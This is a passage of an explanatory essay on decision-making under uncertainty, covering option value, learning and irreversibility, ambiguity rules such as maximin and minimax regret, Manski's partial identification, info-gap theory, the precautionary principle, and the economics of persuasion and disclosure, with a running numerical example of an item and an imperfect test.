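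Fisher argued in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) that the Dixit-Pindyck option value and the quasi-option value are equivalent. Traeger credits Mensink and Requate (2005) with showing that they differ, and works out how. The quasi-option value compares waiting when one can learn in the meantime with waiting when one cannot. The Dixit-Pindyck value compares the best one can do when able to wait and learn with the best one can do when the choice is now or never.

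For the item, the quasi-option value and the Dixit-Pindyck value differ when waiting reduces later payoffs. Suppose it reduces every later payoff by 15%. Committing now is still worth 0.53, waiting and then committing without learning anything is worth 0.45, and waiting for the perfect check is worth 0.81. The quasi-option value is 0.81 − 0.45 = 0.36, and the Dixit-Pindyck value is 0.81 − 0.53 = 0.28. The Dixit-Pindyck value is 0.08 lower because it subtracts the loss from delaying the commitment.

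If waiting halved the payoffs, the value of waiting for the perfect check would be only 0.48, compared with 0.53 for committing now, so one should commit now. The Dixit-Pindyck value would then be zero, but the quasi-option value would still be about 0.21, because anyone who did wait would make a better decision after learning. A positive quasi-option value is therefore not enough to justify waiting. Traeger's rule is to add it to the value of being able to commit later without learning anything, and to wait if the sum exceeds the value of committing now. If waiting reduces the payoffs by 15%, the sum is 0.36 + 0.45 = 0.81, which exceeds 0.53, so one should wait. He considers the Dixit-Pindyck value the simpler guide to the decision, because one waits whenever it is positive, and the quasi-option value more useful for seeing what one gains from learning and what one gives up for it.

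### Will any evidence arrive?

All of this depends on learning something. Fisher says that the option to postpone has value only because the decision-maker is assumed to learn by waiting, and OECD likewise sees nothing to gain from delay if the ignorance cannot be resolved. If waiting brings no new evidence, its option value is zero and only its cost remains. (There can be other reasons to wait, such as a machine that will be cheaper next year, but they have nothing to do with evidence.)

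Evidence sometimes arrives from another source, whether or not anyone commits. In the land model, for example, researchers can study the wild plants while the owner leaves the land alone. Similarly, new weather reports came in during the one-day postponement of the D-Day landings. But such evidence may not arrive in time. If the owner of the item loses 0.1 by waiting, a perfect check worth 0.43 justifies the wait only if it has at least a 23% chance of arriving before the commitment point.

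In other cases, only acting produces evidence. Nobody can learn how a drug affects a million patients without giving it to them, so simply waiting has no option value even though there is plenty to learn. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, point out that this kind of learning can favour either choice. Allowing pollution of a lake to continue provides evidence if the main uncertainty is what the pollution does, while stopping it provides evidence if the main uncertainty is what happens afterwards.

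The remaining possibility is that no evidence will arrive, because the informant has permanently stopped talking or the only sample no longer exists. The choice is then between committing now and giving up for good, and one has to make it on the estimate one already has. An item worth 0.53 now, whose payoffs shrink by 5% a month, will be worth 0.28 after a year and will be just as likely to be defective. People who say "let's wait until we know more" in this position are in effect deciding against the commitment. They may be right to, but they should defend that decision as a refusal.

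Fisher and Hanemann point out that later information can be worthless, either because it changes nobody's beliefs or because it arrives when nobody is free to act on it. Anyone asking for more time should therefore name the evidence they are waiting for, when they expect it, and which result would change the decision.

### Committing in stages

When the only way to get evidence is to act, one can act on a small scale first. A company can run a small trial or sell a product in one town before selling it everywhere. Within a single operation, an abort point also lets people gather evidence before they commit. During an airliner's takeoff, the crew see how the engines behave at takeoff power while they can still stop on the runway, but above a certain speed they have to continue.

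Suppose that the item is a product which its maker can first sell to a tenth of its customers, with a tenth of the gain or loss, and that this pilot always reveals a defect. If the product is sound, the maker goes on to gain the full 1. If it is defective, the maker stops after losing 0.9 instead of 9. After a pass with *f* = 0.1, the expected value of this plan is

0.953 × 1 − 0.047 × 0.9 ≈ 0.91,

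which is most of the 0.95 that a perfect check would have given. The benefit is even greater for an item that nobody has tested, which has a 20% chance of being defective. Committing to it all at once has an expected value of −1.0, while starting with the pilot has one of 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.62. Limiting the first loss makes it worth trying something that would otherwise be a bad bet.

Everything now depends on whether the pilot would reveal a defect. Let *r* be the chance that it does, if there is one. If the maker goes ahead whenever the pilot finds nothing, the expected value for the untested item is

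0.8 − 1.8 × (1 − 0.9*r*) = −1 + 1.62*r*.

The plan is worth following only if the pilot catches at least 62% of defects. If the pilot catches none, it is another test that passes everything, so the maker expects 0.62 but gets −1.0, the same as with no pilot.

A pilot can miss a defect because it differs from the full rollout. Some problems appear only at full scale, such as a footbridge swaying under a crowd but not under ten people. Others are too rare for a small trial. If a product injures one user in 10,000, a pilot with 1,000 users has only about a 10% chance of seeing any injuries, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 users. Some harms take years to appear, long after the pilot ends. The pilot may also get the best staff and the most careful customers, so it tests the product under conditions most buyers will never have.

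Working in stages also fails if the first stage can't be undone. Releasing ten rabbits on an island can lead to the same result as releasing a thousand, because the ten will breed. The loss in the calculation above was limited to 0.9 only because the maker could stop, and an early stage that spreads by itself has no such limit. Even where stopping is possible, more is lost by stopping later, so it helps to decide before the first stage which results would mean stopping.

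### When holding back also commits

Waiting often risks losing the opportunity. A launch window may close, a patient may get too ill for the operation, or a rival may buy the site. The land model leaves out this risk, because leaving the land wild keeps both choices open. For the item, the last column of the earlier table gives the highest acceptable risk. A perfect check is worth waiting for unless the chance of losing the opportunity exceeds 45%, but for one more run on the same instrument the limit is 21%. These limits assume that a lost opportunity is worth 0, and they are lower if a rival's success would leave one worse off than before.

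Fisher and Hanemann studied a case in which the permanent damage comes from waiting. Sewage flows into a lake, and an authority must decide whether to build a treatment plant. If the pollution continues too long, another species of fish may replace the lake trout, and the trout may not return even after the water is clean. Fisher and Hanemann call a period critical if, once the authority has failed to act in it, acting later would never be worthwhile, whatever anyone learned in the meantime. In a critical period, the prospect of learning strengthens the case for building the plant now, because the authority can let the pollution resume if the lake turns out not to have been in danger, but it cannot bring back the trout.

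This definition of a critical period depends on what people value as well as on biology. Even the trout dying out would not make the period critical if they mattered little compared with the authority's other aims. The result also weakens if the permanent damage comes only after a delay. The authority could then wait one period, learn something and still act in time, so the prospect of learning may favour either choice.

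### Does the prospect of learning always favour caution?

If a choice is all-or-nothing and only committing is irreversible, anyone who would wait when expecting a little information would also wait when expecting more. Epstein (1980) gives a short proof of this in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*. The proof assumes that the information arrives whatever one chooses, so it does not cover evidence that comes only from acting.

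The answer is less simple when the choice is how much to commit. Epstein found that a planner who is irreversibly paving farmland for roads should pave less if better information is coming. But he also found cases where the prospect of better information could justify committing either more or less. A household can't get back the money it spends, but if it will soon learn more about its future income, it may reasonably spend more today because it has less need to save against a surprise. A company choosing the size of a factory has a similar problem if it will learn the price of its product before it hires workers. A bigger factory is a bigger irreversible commitment, but it may also let the company profit more if the price is high.

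In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (2002), Narain, Hanemann and Fisher think that economists made too much of these exceptions. They argue that the factory only appears to be an exception, because the smallest factory does not always leave the company most flexible. The disagreement is therefore partly about what "flexible" means rather than about results. They accept that some exceptions are real, and in *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* (2005) they report that the effect fails when people are very reluctant to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another.

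In climate policy, both emissions and spending on pollution controls can be irreversible. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, describes how this gives a government that expects to learn more about climate damage two opposing reasons. It has a reason to emit less now, because it may be unable to undo the damage, and a reason to spend less on pollution controls now, because it can't get that money back if the danger turns out to be small. Which reason is stronger depends on how large and how lasting each loss would be. In *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (1997), Alistair and David Ulph treat the irreversibility as a limit on later policy, since a country that has emitted too much cannot make up for it by emitting less than nothing. If nothing the country is likely to learn would make it want to do so, this limit gives it no reason to cut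 emissions early.

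## How can one choose when the chance of error is unknown?

In the running example, the decision depends only on whether *f*, the chance that the test is broken and passes everything, is above or below 37%. Sometimes even that is unknown. Suppose the instrument is new, nobody has tried it on a known defect, and its makers can say only that *f* is between 0 and 0.5. Economists call this ambiguity, meaning that the decision-maker cannot assign a single probability to the uncertainty. The item has passed once and cannot be rechecked. The expected value of committing is +0.74 if *f* is 0 and −0.24 if *f* is 0.5, while holding back is worth 0 in either case.

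Three well-known rules give these answers:

| Rule | Commit | Hold back | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin expected value: pick the highest worst-case expected value | −0.24 | 0 | Hold back |
| Minimax regret: pick the lowest worst-case regret | 0.24 | 0.74 | Commit |
| Bayesian: pick the highest average, treating all values of *f* in the range as equally likely | +0.22 | 0 | Commit |

Here, an option's regret at a given value of *f* is how much less it is worth than the best option at that value.

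### Preparing for the worst

The statistician Abraham Wald introduced maximin to statistics in the 1940s, and Sniedovich writes in *Wald's Mighty Maximin* that it has since played a vital role in many disciplines. In its simplest form, the rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of committing to the item is −9, so one would hold back after any number of passes, even on a test that was certain to work. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) finds the same problem in public policy. A planner who uses maximin to choose between a familiar policy and an uncertain new one keeps the familiar policy whatever the evidence. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) describes this failure to learn as typical of maximin models.

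The version in the table is less extreme, because it compares worst expected values. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) motivates it with a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Two urns each hold 100 balls, all red or black. Urn A has 50 of each colour, and nobody knows the mix in urn B. A correct bet on the colour of a ball pays $100. People often don't mind which colour they bet on, but would rather bet on urn A than on urn B. No single probability explains this, because if black were less likely than 50% in urn B, red would be more likely, and a bet on red from urn B would beat any bet on urn A.

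Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that people consider a set of probabilities for urn B and judge each bet by whichever is worst for that bet. They prove that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if doing this. Most of the conditions are the usual ones for expected utility, but two are different. One allows for hedging: if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. For example, a bet on red and a bet on black from urn B together pay $100 for certain. The other requires only that mixing both options with the same sure outcome never reverses a preference, whereas the usual theory requires this for a mixture with any third option.

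The best argument for maximin is that it guarantees a minimum expected value. Holding back has an expected value of 0 wherever *f* lies in the range, while committing guarantees only −0.24. Critics complain that the rule treats nature as an enemy. *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* replies that the hostile "Nature" in these models is only a way to express the decision-maker's attitude to risk, not a claim about reality.

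Even with that reply, the rule still depends on where somebody sets the end of the range, which is often the part that people know least about. If the makers had put the upper limit at 0.36, one would commit, but at 0.38 one would hold back.

### Limiting regret

L. J. Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951. Under this rule, one chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse one does than with the best available choice. Holding back when the test was certain to work gives a regret of 0.74. Committing when *f* was 0.5 gives a regret of 0.24. Committing has the smaller maximum regret, so the rule favors it.

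*Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) calls maximin intentionally ultra-conservative and defends minimax regret, arguing that a choice with a small maximum regret is close to the best one in every possible case. Here, committing is never more than 0.24 short of the best choice, while holding back can be 0.74 short. When there are two options and one has a known value, minimax regret means choosing as if the uncertain option were worth the midpoint of its range, as *Using Ordinal Voting* derives for its planner. Relative to holding back, committing is worth between −0.24 and +0.74. The midpoint is +0.25, so one commits.

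If one can commit any share of the stakes, minimax regret favours committing only part of them. Committing 76% gives a regret of about 0.18 at both ends of the range, which is lower than the maximum regret from committing everything or nothing. Under maximin, one would still commit nothing.

The standard objection is that the choice can depend on options that nobody would take. Suppose that instead of using the item one could sue the maker of the test, which would be worth −1 if *f* is 0 and 0.6 if *f* is 0.5. The best option at *f* = 0.5 is now worth 0.6, so the maximum regret from committing rises from 0.24 to 0.84. The maximum regret is still 0.74 from holding back, and it is 1.74 from suing. Under this rule one should now hold back instead of committing, although one should not sue and nothing about the item has changed. Defenders can rightly say that a new option changes what one might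 miss, but that seems a poor reason to change one's mind between two other options. This dependence on unchosen options also lets anyone who controls the list of options influence the result.

### Averaging over the range

A Bayesian gives *f* a probability distribution despite the ambiguity. With a uniform prior, which treats all values between 0 and 0.5 as equally likely, the average *f* is 0.25. Only this average matters for a single run of the test, so the calculation is the same as for a known *f* of 0.25. After a pass, the chance of a defect is 7.8% and committing is worth +0.22.

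Unlike the other two rules, this one uses the whole range rather than its extremes. It is also more consistent. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) explains that a Bayesian's plan before seeing the data is still the best choice afterwards, which is not generally true for someone who guards against the worst of several priors.

A decision-maker who follows maximin can choose a plan before a test and then abandon it after getting the result the plan provided for. In the item example, suppose that a pass also earns them a bonus of 3, whatever they do next. Before the test, maximin favours planning to commit after a pass, because that plan's worst expected value is 2.46, compared with 2.34 for never committing. A broken test passes more items, so the bonus offsets some of the harm from trusting it. After a pass, the decision-maker has the bonus either way, and the worst expected value of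 committing is again 0.24 below that of holding back, so maximin now favours holding back.

The objection to the Bayesian answer is that somebody had to invent the prior. The meaning of "equally likely" depends on how one describes the problem. Someone could just as reasonably treat all *odds* of a fault from 0 to 1:1 as equally likely. The average *f* is then 0.31, and committing is worth +0.11 instead of +0.22. If the range of *f* extended to 0.7, committing would be worth +0.03 under a uniform prior over *f* and −0.21 under a uniform prior over the odds, so the decision would depend on which of the two was assumed to be uniform.

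The Bayesian rule and the two worst-case rules are extreme cases of a more general approach. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) sets out versions of maximin and minimax regret that use a set of priors. Both give the Bayesian answer if the set contains only one prior, and both become the pure worst-case rules if it contains every possible prior. A decision-maker can therefore rule out the priors that the evidence makes absurd without settling on one.

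### Reporting the range

All three rules require an honest range, and analysts often don't provide one. In *Credible Social Planning Under Uncertainty*, Manski (2023) criticises what he calls "incredible certitude", meaning exact predictions that rest on assumptions nobody can support. In 2010, for instance, the US Congressional Budget Office and a congressional tax committee estimated that the Obamacare health-care reform would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. They gave no margin of error, and the media largely reported the figure as fact. Manski thinks the office should have published a low and a high estimate.

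Sometimes several exact answers compete. Manski and a colleague compared murder rates in the United States in 1975, when the death penalty was illegal nationwide, and in 1977, when 32 states had it. In those states the rate fell from 10.3 to 9.7 per 100,000 people. In the other states it fell from 8.0 to 6.9. The same four numbers support three conclusions:

- Comparing the 32 states with themselves two years earlier suggests that the death penalty reduced the rate by 0.6.
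- Comparing them with the other states in 1977 suggests that it raised the rate by 2.8.
- Comparing the changes in the two groups suggests that it raised the rate by 0.5.

Each estimate is right if its own assumption holds, for example that nothing else affecting murder changed in those two years. A researcher who publishes only one of them hides how heavily the result depends on the assumption. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), Manski blames this on the extra credit scientists get for strong findings and the public's desire for simple recommendations.

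Manski's alternative, partial identification, is to work out every answer that fits both the data and the assumptions one can defend. Suppose a company asks for 100 devices back for inspection, gets 80, and finds 4 defects. Between 4% and 24% of the 100 are defective, depending on how many of the 20 missing devices are. To estimate 5%, the rate among the returned devices, one must assume that the missing devices are like the others. Asking for 1,000 devices would not narrow the range if a fifth of them still went missing. Systematic error presents the same difficulty, which Manski considers a deeper problem than small samples.

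An analyst following Manski would report that the item's chance of a defect after a pass is between 2.6% and 12.4%, instead of a single 7.8%. The decision-maker then chooses within that range, using a rule such as minimax regret. This keeps the evidence separate from the attitude to risk, so people who disagree about one can still agree about the other.

The analyst still has to decide which assumptions are defensible. In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) point out that too narrow a range of possibilities makes some options look clearly inferior when they aren't, while too wide a range leaves bad options under consideration. They admit that telling people to be "credible" or "realistic" doesn't settle how wide the range should be. They propose grading each possibility from 0 to 1 by how fully it belongs in the range, instead of ruling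 it in or out.

Suppose values of *f* up to 0.5 belong fully to the range, and values from there to 0.9 have a grade of 0.2. At *f* = 0.9, committing is worth −0.86. Under ordinary minimax regret, extending the range to 0.9 would make one hold back, since the regret of 0.86 from committing exceeds the 0.74 from holding back. Multiplying that 0.86 by 0.2 reduces it to 0.17, and one commits. Dominitz and Manski find that minimax regret and expected value still behave sensibly with such weights, but that maximin often doesn't. For example, if all the results have positive values, multiplying one by a small weight can turn an unlikely good result into the worst case. The grades make the cut-off less abrupt, but someone still has to choose them, and 0.2 is no easier to justify than a cut-off at 0.5.

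### How much error can a plan survive?

Info-gap theory avoids choosing a range altogether. One sets a minimum acceptable result and picks the option that can tolerate the largest error in the estimates while still achieving it. Ben-Haim, who developed the theory, offers it as an answer to the optimizer's curse that doesn't require a prior. For an option with an estimated value *v*, a typical error *s* and a required value *c*, his formula for robustness is

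(*v* − *c*) / *s*.

In the shrinkage example, option A had an estimate of 1.2 with an error of 0.5, and option B had an estimate of 2.0 with an error of 2. If the decision-maker needs at least 0.5, A has a robustness of 1.4 and B only 0.75, so A is better. If the decision-maker needs at least 1.0, A's robustness falls to 0.4 and B's to 0.5, so B is better. A decision-maker who needs the full 1.2 from A has no margin for error.

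Robustness can rank options in the same order as their probability of success, even though it is not itself a probability. Ben-Haim calls this agreement in ranking the proxy property. It holds for A and B if their true values are normally distributed around the estimates, with the stated errors as standard deviations. In that case, A has a 92% chance of reaching 0.5 and B has a 77% chance. One can use the robustness ranking without knowing the probabilities, but only with some reason to believe that the property holds.

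For the item, the choice depends on the requirement. Suppose the first estimate of *f* is 0.1. If the decision-maker needs an expected value of at least 0.2, committing achieves it as long as *f* is no higher than 0.26, and holding back never does. If 0 is enough, holding back achieves it however wrong the estimate is. A requirement of 0.2 is real for a business that will close unless it earns that much, but it is as arbitrary as any prior if someone picks it because it sounds reasonable.

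The main objection to info-gap theory, made by Moshe Sniedovich in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011), is that it looks for robustness only near an initial estimate that may be poor, and so cannot deal with severe uncertainty. Suppose an unknown quantity lies between 0 and 10 and the best guess is 3. Plan P works everywhere except between 3.5 and 3.6, while plan Q works only between 2 and 4. Info-gap theory favours Q because it tolerates an error of 1 in the guess and P tolerates an error of only 0.5, even though P works over 99% of the range and Q over 20%.

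Ben-Haim argues that under severe uncertainty nobody knows how wrong the estimate could be, so there is no worst case to prepare for and no complete range to search. Measuring outwards from the best available estimate then makes use of what one does know. This argument is reasonable when the quantity has no natural limit, but less convincing for a fault probability, which must lie between 0 and 1. It also fails when the estimate shares the test's systematic error, because the search then starts in the wrong place and the resulting margin looks reassuring. Even Jan Sprenger, a philosopher who recommends this kind of robustness for environmental decisions, asks what justifies starting from a single estimate that may be highly biased.

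### Who has to prove what?

In environmental law, the usual response to unknown risks is the precautionary principle. It has no agreed definition, and *The precautionary principle and the theory of choice under uncertainty* (Quiggin, 2004) cites a count of fourteen definitions. Under the version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Many versions go further and shift the burden of proof, so that whoever proposes a new activity has to show that it is safe. Without such a principle, a liberal society generally allows an activity until someone shows that it is dangerous.

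A burden of proof needs a standard of proof. An untested item has an 80% chance of being sound, so it would meet a standard of "more likely than not", even though committing to it has an expected value of −1.0. Committing breaks even when the chance of a defect is 10%, so the standard should be a 90% chance that the item is sound, or higher if the loss were larger. Requiring complete proof would rule out committing, whatever the stakes.

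Statistical tests have a burden of proof too. Manski notes that the usual recommendation in drug trials is to keep the existing treatment unless the data reject the hypothesis that the new one is no different. Quiggin argues that this kind of caution makes sense only if keeping things as they are is the safe option. Finding no significant evidence of harm does not show that a product is safe.

Economists have defined the precautionary principle more exactly in several ways. Some equate it with maximin. *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2022) describes another definition, from Gollier, Jullien and Treich, in which precaution means doing less of a risky activity before learning about it than one would do without the uncertainty. This is close to the reasoning behind quasi-option value, and it gives no reason for precaution when nothing more will be learned.

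In his own version, Quiggin argues that every formal model leaves something out, that the omissions usually make a project look better than it is, and that the error is greatest for the projects people understand least. Choosing the highest estimate therefore favours poorly understood options, and a burden of proof on those options corrects the bias without needing later evidence. He cites the long record of over-optimistic forecasts for investment projects. The argument works best where omissions consistently make projects look better than they are. A model of a new vaccine could just as easily leave out benefits, such as protection for people who never received it.

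The most serious difficulty with the precautionary principle is that both acting and not acting can be dangerous. Quiggin gives the example of restricting nuclear power, which might lead to more coal burning, though the risks of both are poorly understood. If the principle forbids anything that might cause a catastrophe, it forbids both choices and gives no guidance. Its defenders can limit it to cases where one option is clearly safer, such as avoiding a new chemical that people can easily do without, but then it doesn't apply to many of the hardest decisions.

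Precaution can also be hard to undo. Guillouet and Martimort model an activity that brings steady benefits but may lead to an irreversible catastrophe. Once the accumulated activity passes an unknown tipping point, the catastrophe becomes more likely, and further restraint no longer helps. The best policy therefore depends on the probability that the activity has already passed that point. If society commits in advance to a schedule that ignores this changing probability, it restricts the activity too much and for too long. They treat a constitutional precautionary principle as such a commitment and conclude that it reduces welfare. Their result is a stronger argument against a rule that nobody can revise than against caution that people can relax as they learn.

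### When the rules agree

The maximin, minimax regret and Bayesian rules agree whenever the whole range of *f* is on one side of 0.37, so someone who is torn between them may do better to narrow the range than to settle the philosophy. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice "objectively rational" if its expected value is at least as high as the alternative's under every prior in the set, and maximin then serves for the cases which that test leaves open. If the range of *f* starts at 0, its upper limit determines what each rule recommends:

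| Upper limit of *f* | Worst value of committing | Maximin | Minimax regret | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.13 | Commit | Commit | Commit |
| 0.5 | −0.24 | Hold back | Commit | Commit |
| 0.8 | −0.72 | Hold back | Commit | Hold back |
| 1.0 | −1.00 | Hold back | Hold back | Hold back |

The size of the possible loss matters in the same way. With *f* between 0 and 0.5, all three rules favour committing if a defective item loses less than about 7. Maximin switches to holding back at that point, the Bayesian rule at about 11.8 and minimax regret at about 12.4. The rules therefore disagree only when the loss is between about 7 and 12.4.

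Maximin and minimax regret always agree if the best available option is worth the same whatever the truth is, because each option's regret is then that fixed amount minus its value. They disagree about the item because trusting a good test would gain 0.74, while the best one can do with a bad test is 0. The larger the gain one might miss, the more minimax regret favours committing, whereas maximin is unaffected.

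Maximin does not always favour holding back. If refusing the item could lead to a loss of 0.5, perhaps because a hospital would run out of equipment, the worst case for holding back would be −0.5. The worst case for committing is −0.24, so maximin would favour committing.

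## What changes when someone with a stake in the decision supplies the evidence?

Evidence often comes from someone who wants a particular decision. In the running example, the test could be broken, but nobody had broken it on purpose. Suppose instead that a supplier makes the item and earns the same from a sale whether or not the item is sound, so it always wants the buyer to commit. The buyer still gains 1 from a sound item, loses 9 on a defective one and gets 0 by holding back. How much the buyer can learn then depends on whether the supplier can lie and who chooses the test.

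### Claims that nobody can verify

If the supplier can only say that the item is sound, it will say so about every item. The claim is equally likely whether the item is sound or defective, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The chance of a defect stays at 20%, and the buyer does not buy. Economists call such claims cheap talk, because the supplier loses nothing by making them and nobody can verify them. American analysts relied on claims like this from the Iraqi informant code-named Curveball before the 2003 war.

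Claims that cannot be checked can still be informative when the person making them and the decision-maker want similar things. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender who advises a decision-maker. In the model, the sender in effect reports only a range in which the truth lies, and the report can be more precise when their interests are closer.

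Suppose a government department knows the true cost of a project, but the treasury knows only that it is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £100 million. The treasury wants to pay exactly the true cost, but the department always wants £10 million more. If the treasury believed exact figures, the department would add £10 million to them, so the treasury can't believe them. But it can believe the department about whether the cost is below or above £30 million. It would then pay £15 million or £65 million, the middle of each range. If the true cost is £30 million, the department wants £40 million, which is equally far from both payments. If the true cost is lower, the department prefers the smaller payment and has no reason to exaggerate.

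| How much extra the department wants | Most detailed report the treasury can believe |
|---|---|
| £5 million | Below 13, 13 to 47, or above 47 |
| £10 million | Below 30, or above 30 |
| £25 million or more | Nothing |

The ranges are widest at the top, because a high figure is what the department would report if it were exaggerating. (The theorem behind this is correct, but Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum*, found incorrect statements in its proof, 39 years after publication.)

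### Why verifiable facts tend to come out

The result is very different if the supplier can prove what it says. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The buyer can count the apples later, so the seller can't lie about the number but can be vague. A seller with 100 apples will say so. Silence then implies 99 or fewer, so a seller with 99 will also say so, and the same reasoning continues down to zero. A buyer who hears "at least six" should therefore expect exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven".

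Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman with several pieces of data who can hide any of them but can't falsify them. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything. Neither result relies on competition or the seller's reputation. If everyone knew that the supplier had run a perfect test on the item, the buyer would treat silence as proof of a defect and do as well as if they had run the test themselves.

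In practice, though, most restaurants don't display their hygiene grades unless they have to. The result depends on several conditions that often fail.

The buyer has to know when the supplier is withholding evidence. Milgrom assumes that the buyer can detect any withholding. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes what happens when they can't. If tests are sometimes inconclusive, a seller can stay silent about a bad result and let the buyer think there was no result. Suppose only 5% of items were defective, so buyers would commit without a test, and the supplier's test is inconclusive half the time but otherwise perfect. Of a thousand items, the supplier can prove 475 sound and says nothing about the other 525. Only 50 of those 525 (9.5%) are defective, just below the break-even 10%. The buyer therefore commits to all of them, including about 25 the supplier knows are defective.

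Grossman also warns that his result does not hold when disclosure is burdensome. He gives the example of a doctor who would have to put a patient through years of medical school to explain a contribution to research on ulcers. A seller may then stay silent only because the proof is too hard to provide, so the buyer can't assume the worst.

Milgrom considers a buyer who has time to take in only some of the salesman's data, and finds that the salesman shows the most favourable pieces. Suppose the supplier runs the original test twenty times, on a working instrument with random errors, and shows the buyer three passes. A buyer who thinks there were only three runs will put the chance of a defect at 0.03%. But a defective item passes at least three of twenty runs about 32% of the time, and a sound one almost always does, so the chance is actually about 7.5%. The buyer needs to know how many runs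 there were and how many the item passed.

Finally, people have to be suspicious enough when information is missing. In a laboratory experiment, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*) found that people with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many recipients were not sceptical enough about what was missing, at least without repeated feedback. Someone making a one-off irreversible decision gets no such feedback before committing, so there is little reason to expect them to do better.

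### A test designed to produce a pass

A supplier that can't hide results may still be able to decide what to find out. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, ask how much someone can gain by designing an investigation whose result they must report honestly. In their example, a prosecutor wants convictions, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. An investigation that always revealed the truth would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor gets more convictions from one that implicates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. It implicates 60% of defendants, and because half of those are guilty, the judge convicts them all. The judge can't do better than this, even knowing how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

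The supplier can do the same with the item. A good test from its point of view passes every sound item, since failing one only loses a sale. It also passes as many defective items as it can without making the buyer refuse. Let *x* be the share of defective items that pass. Per thousand items, 800 sound ones and 200*x* defective ones pass. The buyer commits as long as no more than 10% of these are defective, so the supplier sets

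200*x* / (800 + 200*x*) = 0.1,

which gives *x* = 4/9, or about 44%. Out of a thousand items, 889 pass, of which 89 are defective. A pass therefore means exactly a 90% chance that the item is sound, and a fail means that it is certainly defective.

| Test | Sound items that pass | Defective items that pass | Sales per 1,000 items | Buyer's expected value per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0 | 0 |
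| Supplier's design | 100% | 44% | 889 | 0 |
| Original test | 95% | 10% | 780 | +0.58 |
| Perfect test | 100% | 0% | 800 | +0.80 |

The buyer gains 1 on 800 of the thousand items and loses 9 on 89 of them, which cancels out. They are no better off on average than if there had been no test, although the supplier reported every result truthfully and disclosed how the test works. (At exactly 90% the buyer is indifferent, but the supplier could make the test very slightly stricter to give them a reason to commit.)

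If a defective item lost 99 instead of 9, the supplier would have to design a much better test, one that passed only about 4% of defective items. The buyer's expected value would still be 0. If the loss were below 4, the buyer would commit without a test, and the supplier would have no reason to provide one. This fits Kamenica and Gentzkow's finding that bringing the two sides' interests closer can reduce how much information passes between them, the opposite of its effect in cheap talk.

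The argument depends on the supplier being unable to change or conceal the result afterwards. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that this is realistic in several settings. In the United States, for example, prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and leading medical journals require researchers to register a clinical trial before enrolling anyone. These rules prevent people from hiding results, but not from designing a study likely to give the result they want.

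*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models a reporting institution that may not be independent. There is some chance that the institution issues whatever message its superiors want, and the audience can't tell whether it has. For the item, a laboratory that passes everything because the supplier pressures it has the same effect as a broken instrument, so *f* includes the chance of this.

The supplier's test left the buyer no margin for such doubts. If *f* is 0.1, half of all defective items pass and the chance of a defect after a pass is 11.1%, so the buyer should hold back. The supplier can still make the sale with a stricter test, which passes only 38% of defective items when the laboratory is honest. If *f* is above 44%, no test design can persuade the buyer. A supplier can therefore have a selfish reason to pay for a laboratory that it can't influence. Even an independent laboratory is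 not enough if the supplier controls what reaches it, as in the Bre-X gold fraud of the 1990s.

### Inspecting at random

When nobody can recheck the item itself, the buyer can try to change the supplier's behaviour, for example by inspecting the supplier's work without warning. Suppose the supplier has agreed to run the original test but could skip it and report a pass. Skipping it is worth 0.2 to the supplier in saved money and extra sales, and the fine for being caught is 2. Inspecting one time in ten is then enough to make skipping the test unprofitable. The threat of inspection also makes the items that nobody inspects more trustworthy.

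A buyer who expects the supplier to run the tests has no reason to pay for inspections. Suppose each inspection costs the buyer 0.1. Catching a skipped test saves the buyer 1 on average, because committing to an untested item has an expected value of −1.0. Inspecting is therefore worthwhile only if the supplier skips the test more than 10% of the time. If the supplier skips less often, the buyer stops inspecting, and then the supplier starts skipping again. In the stable outcome of this inspection game, the buyer randomly inspects 10% of the time and the supplier randomly skips the test 10% of the time.

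Doubling the fine would halve the number of inspections in this outcome, but the supplier would skip the test just as often. How often the supplier skips it depends only on what an inspection costs the buyer and what it saves. To make skipping less frequent, the buyer can make inspections cheaper, or commit to inspecting slightly more than 10% of the time even when everything seems to be in order. An inspectorate with its own budget and a fixed quota of visits is one way to make that commitment.

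### Making the supplier pay later

Sometimes the truth emerges only after a decision can no longer be reversed, but the prospect of paying for a defect can still influence what the supplier does beforehand. Grossman analyses warranties in this way. A buyer may be unable to judge how well a car is built, but anyone can see whether it breaks down, so the seller can promise to pay if it does.

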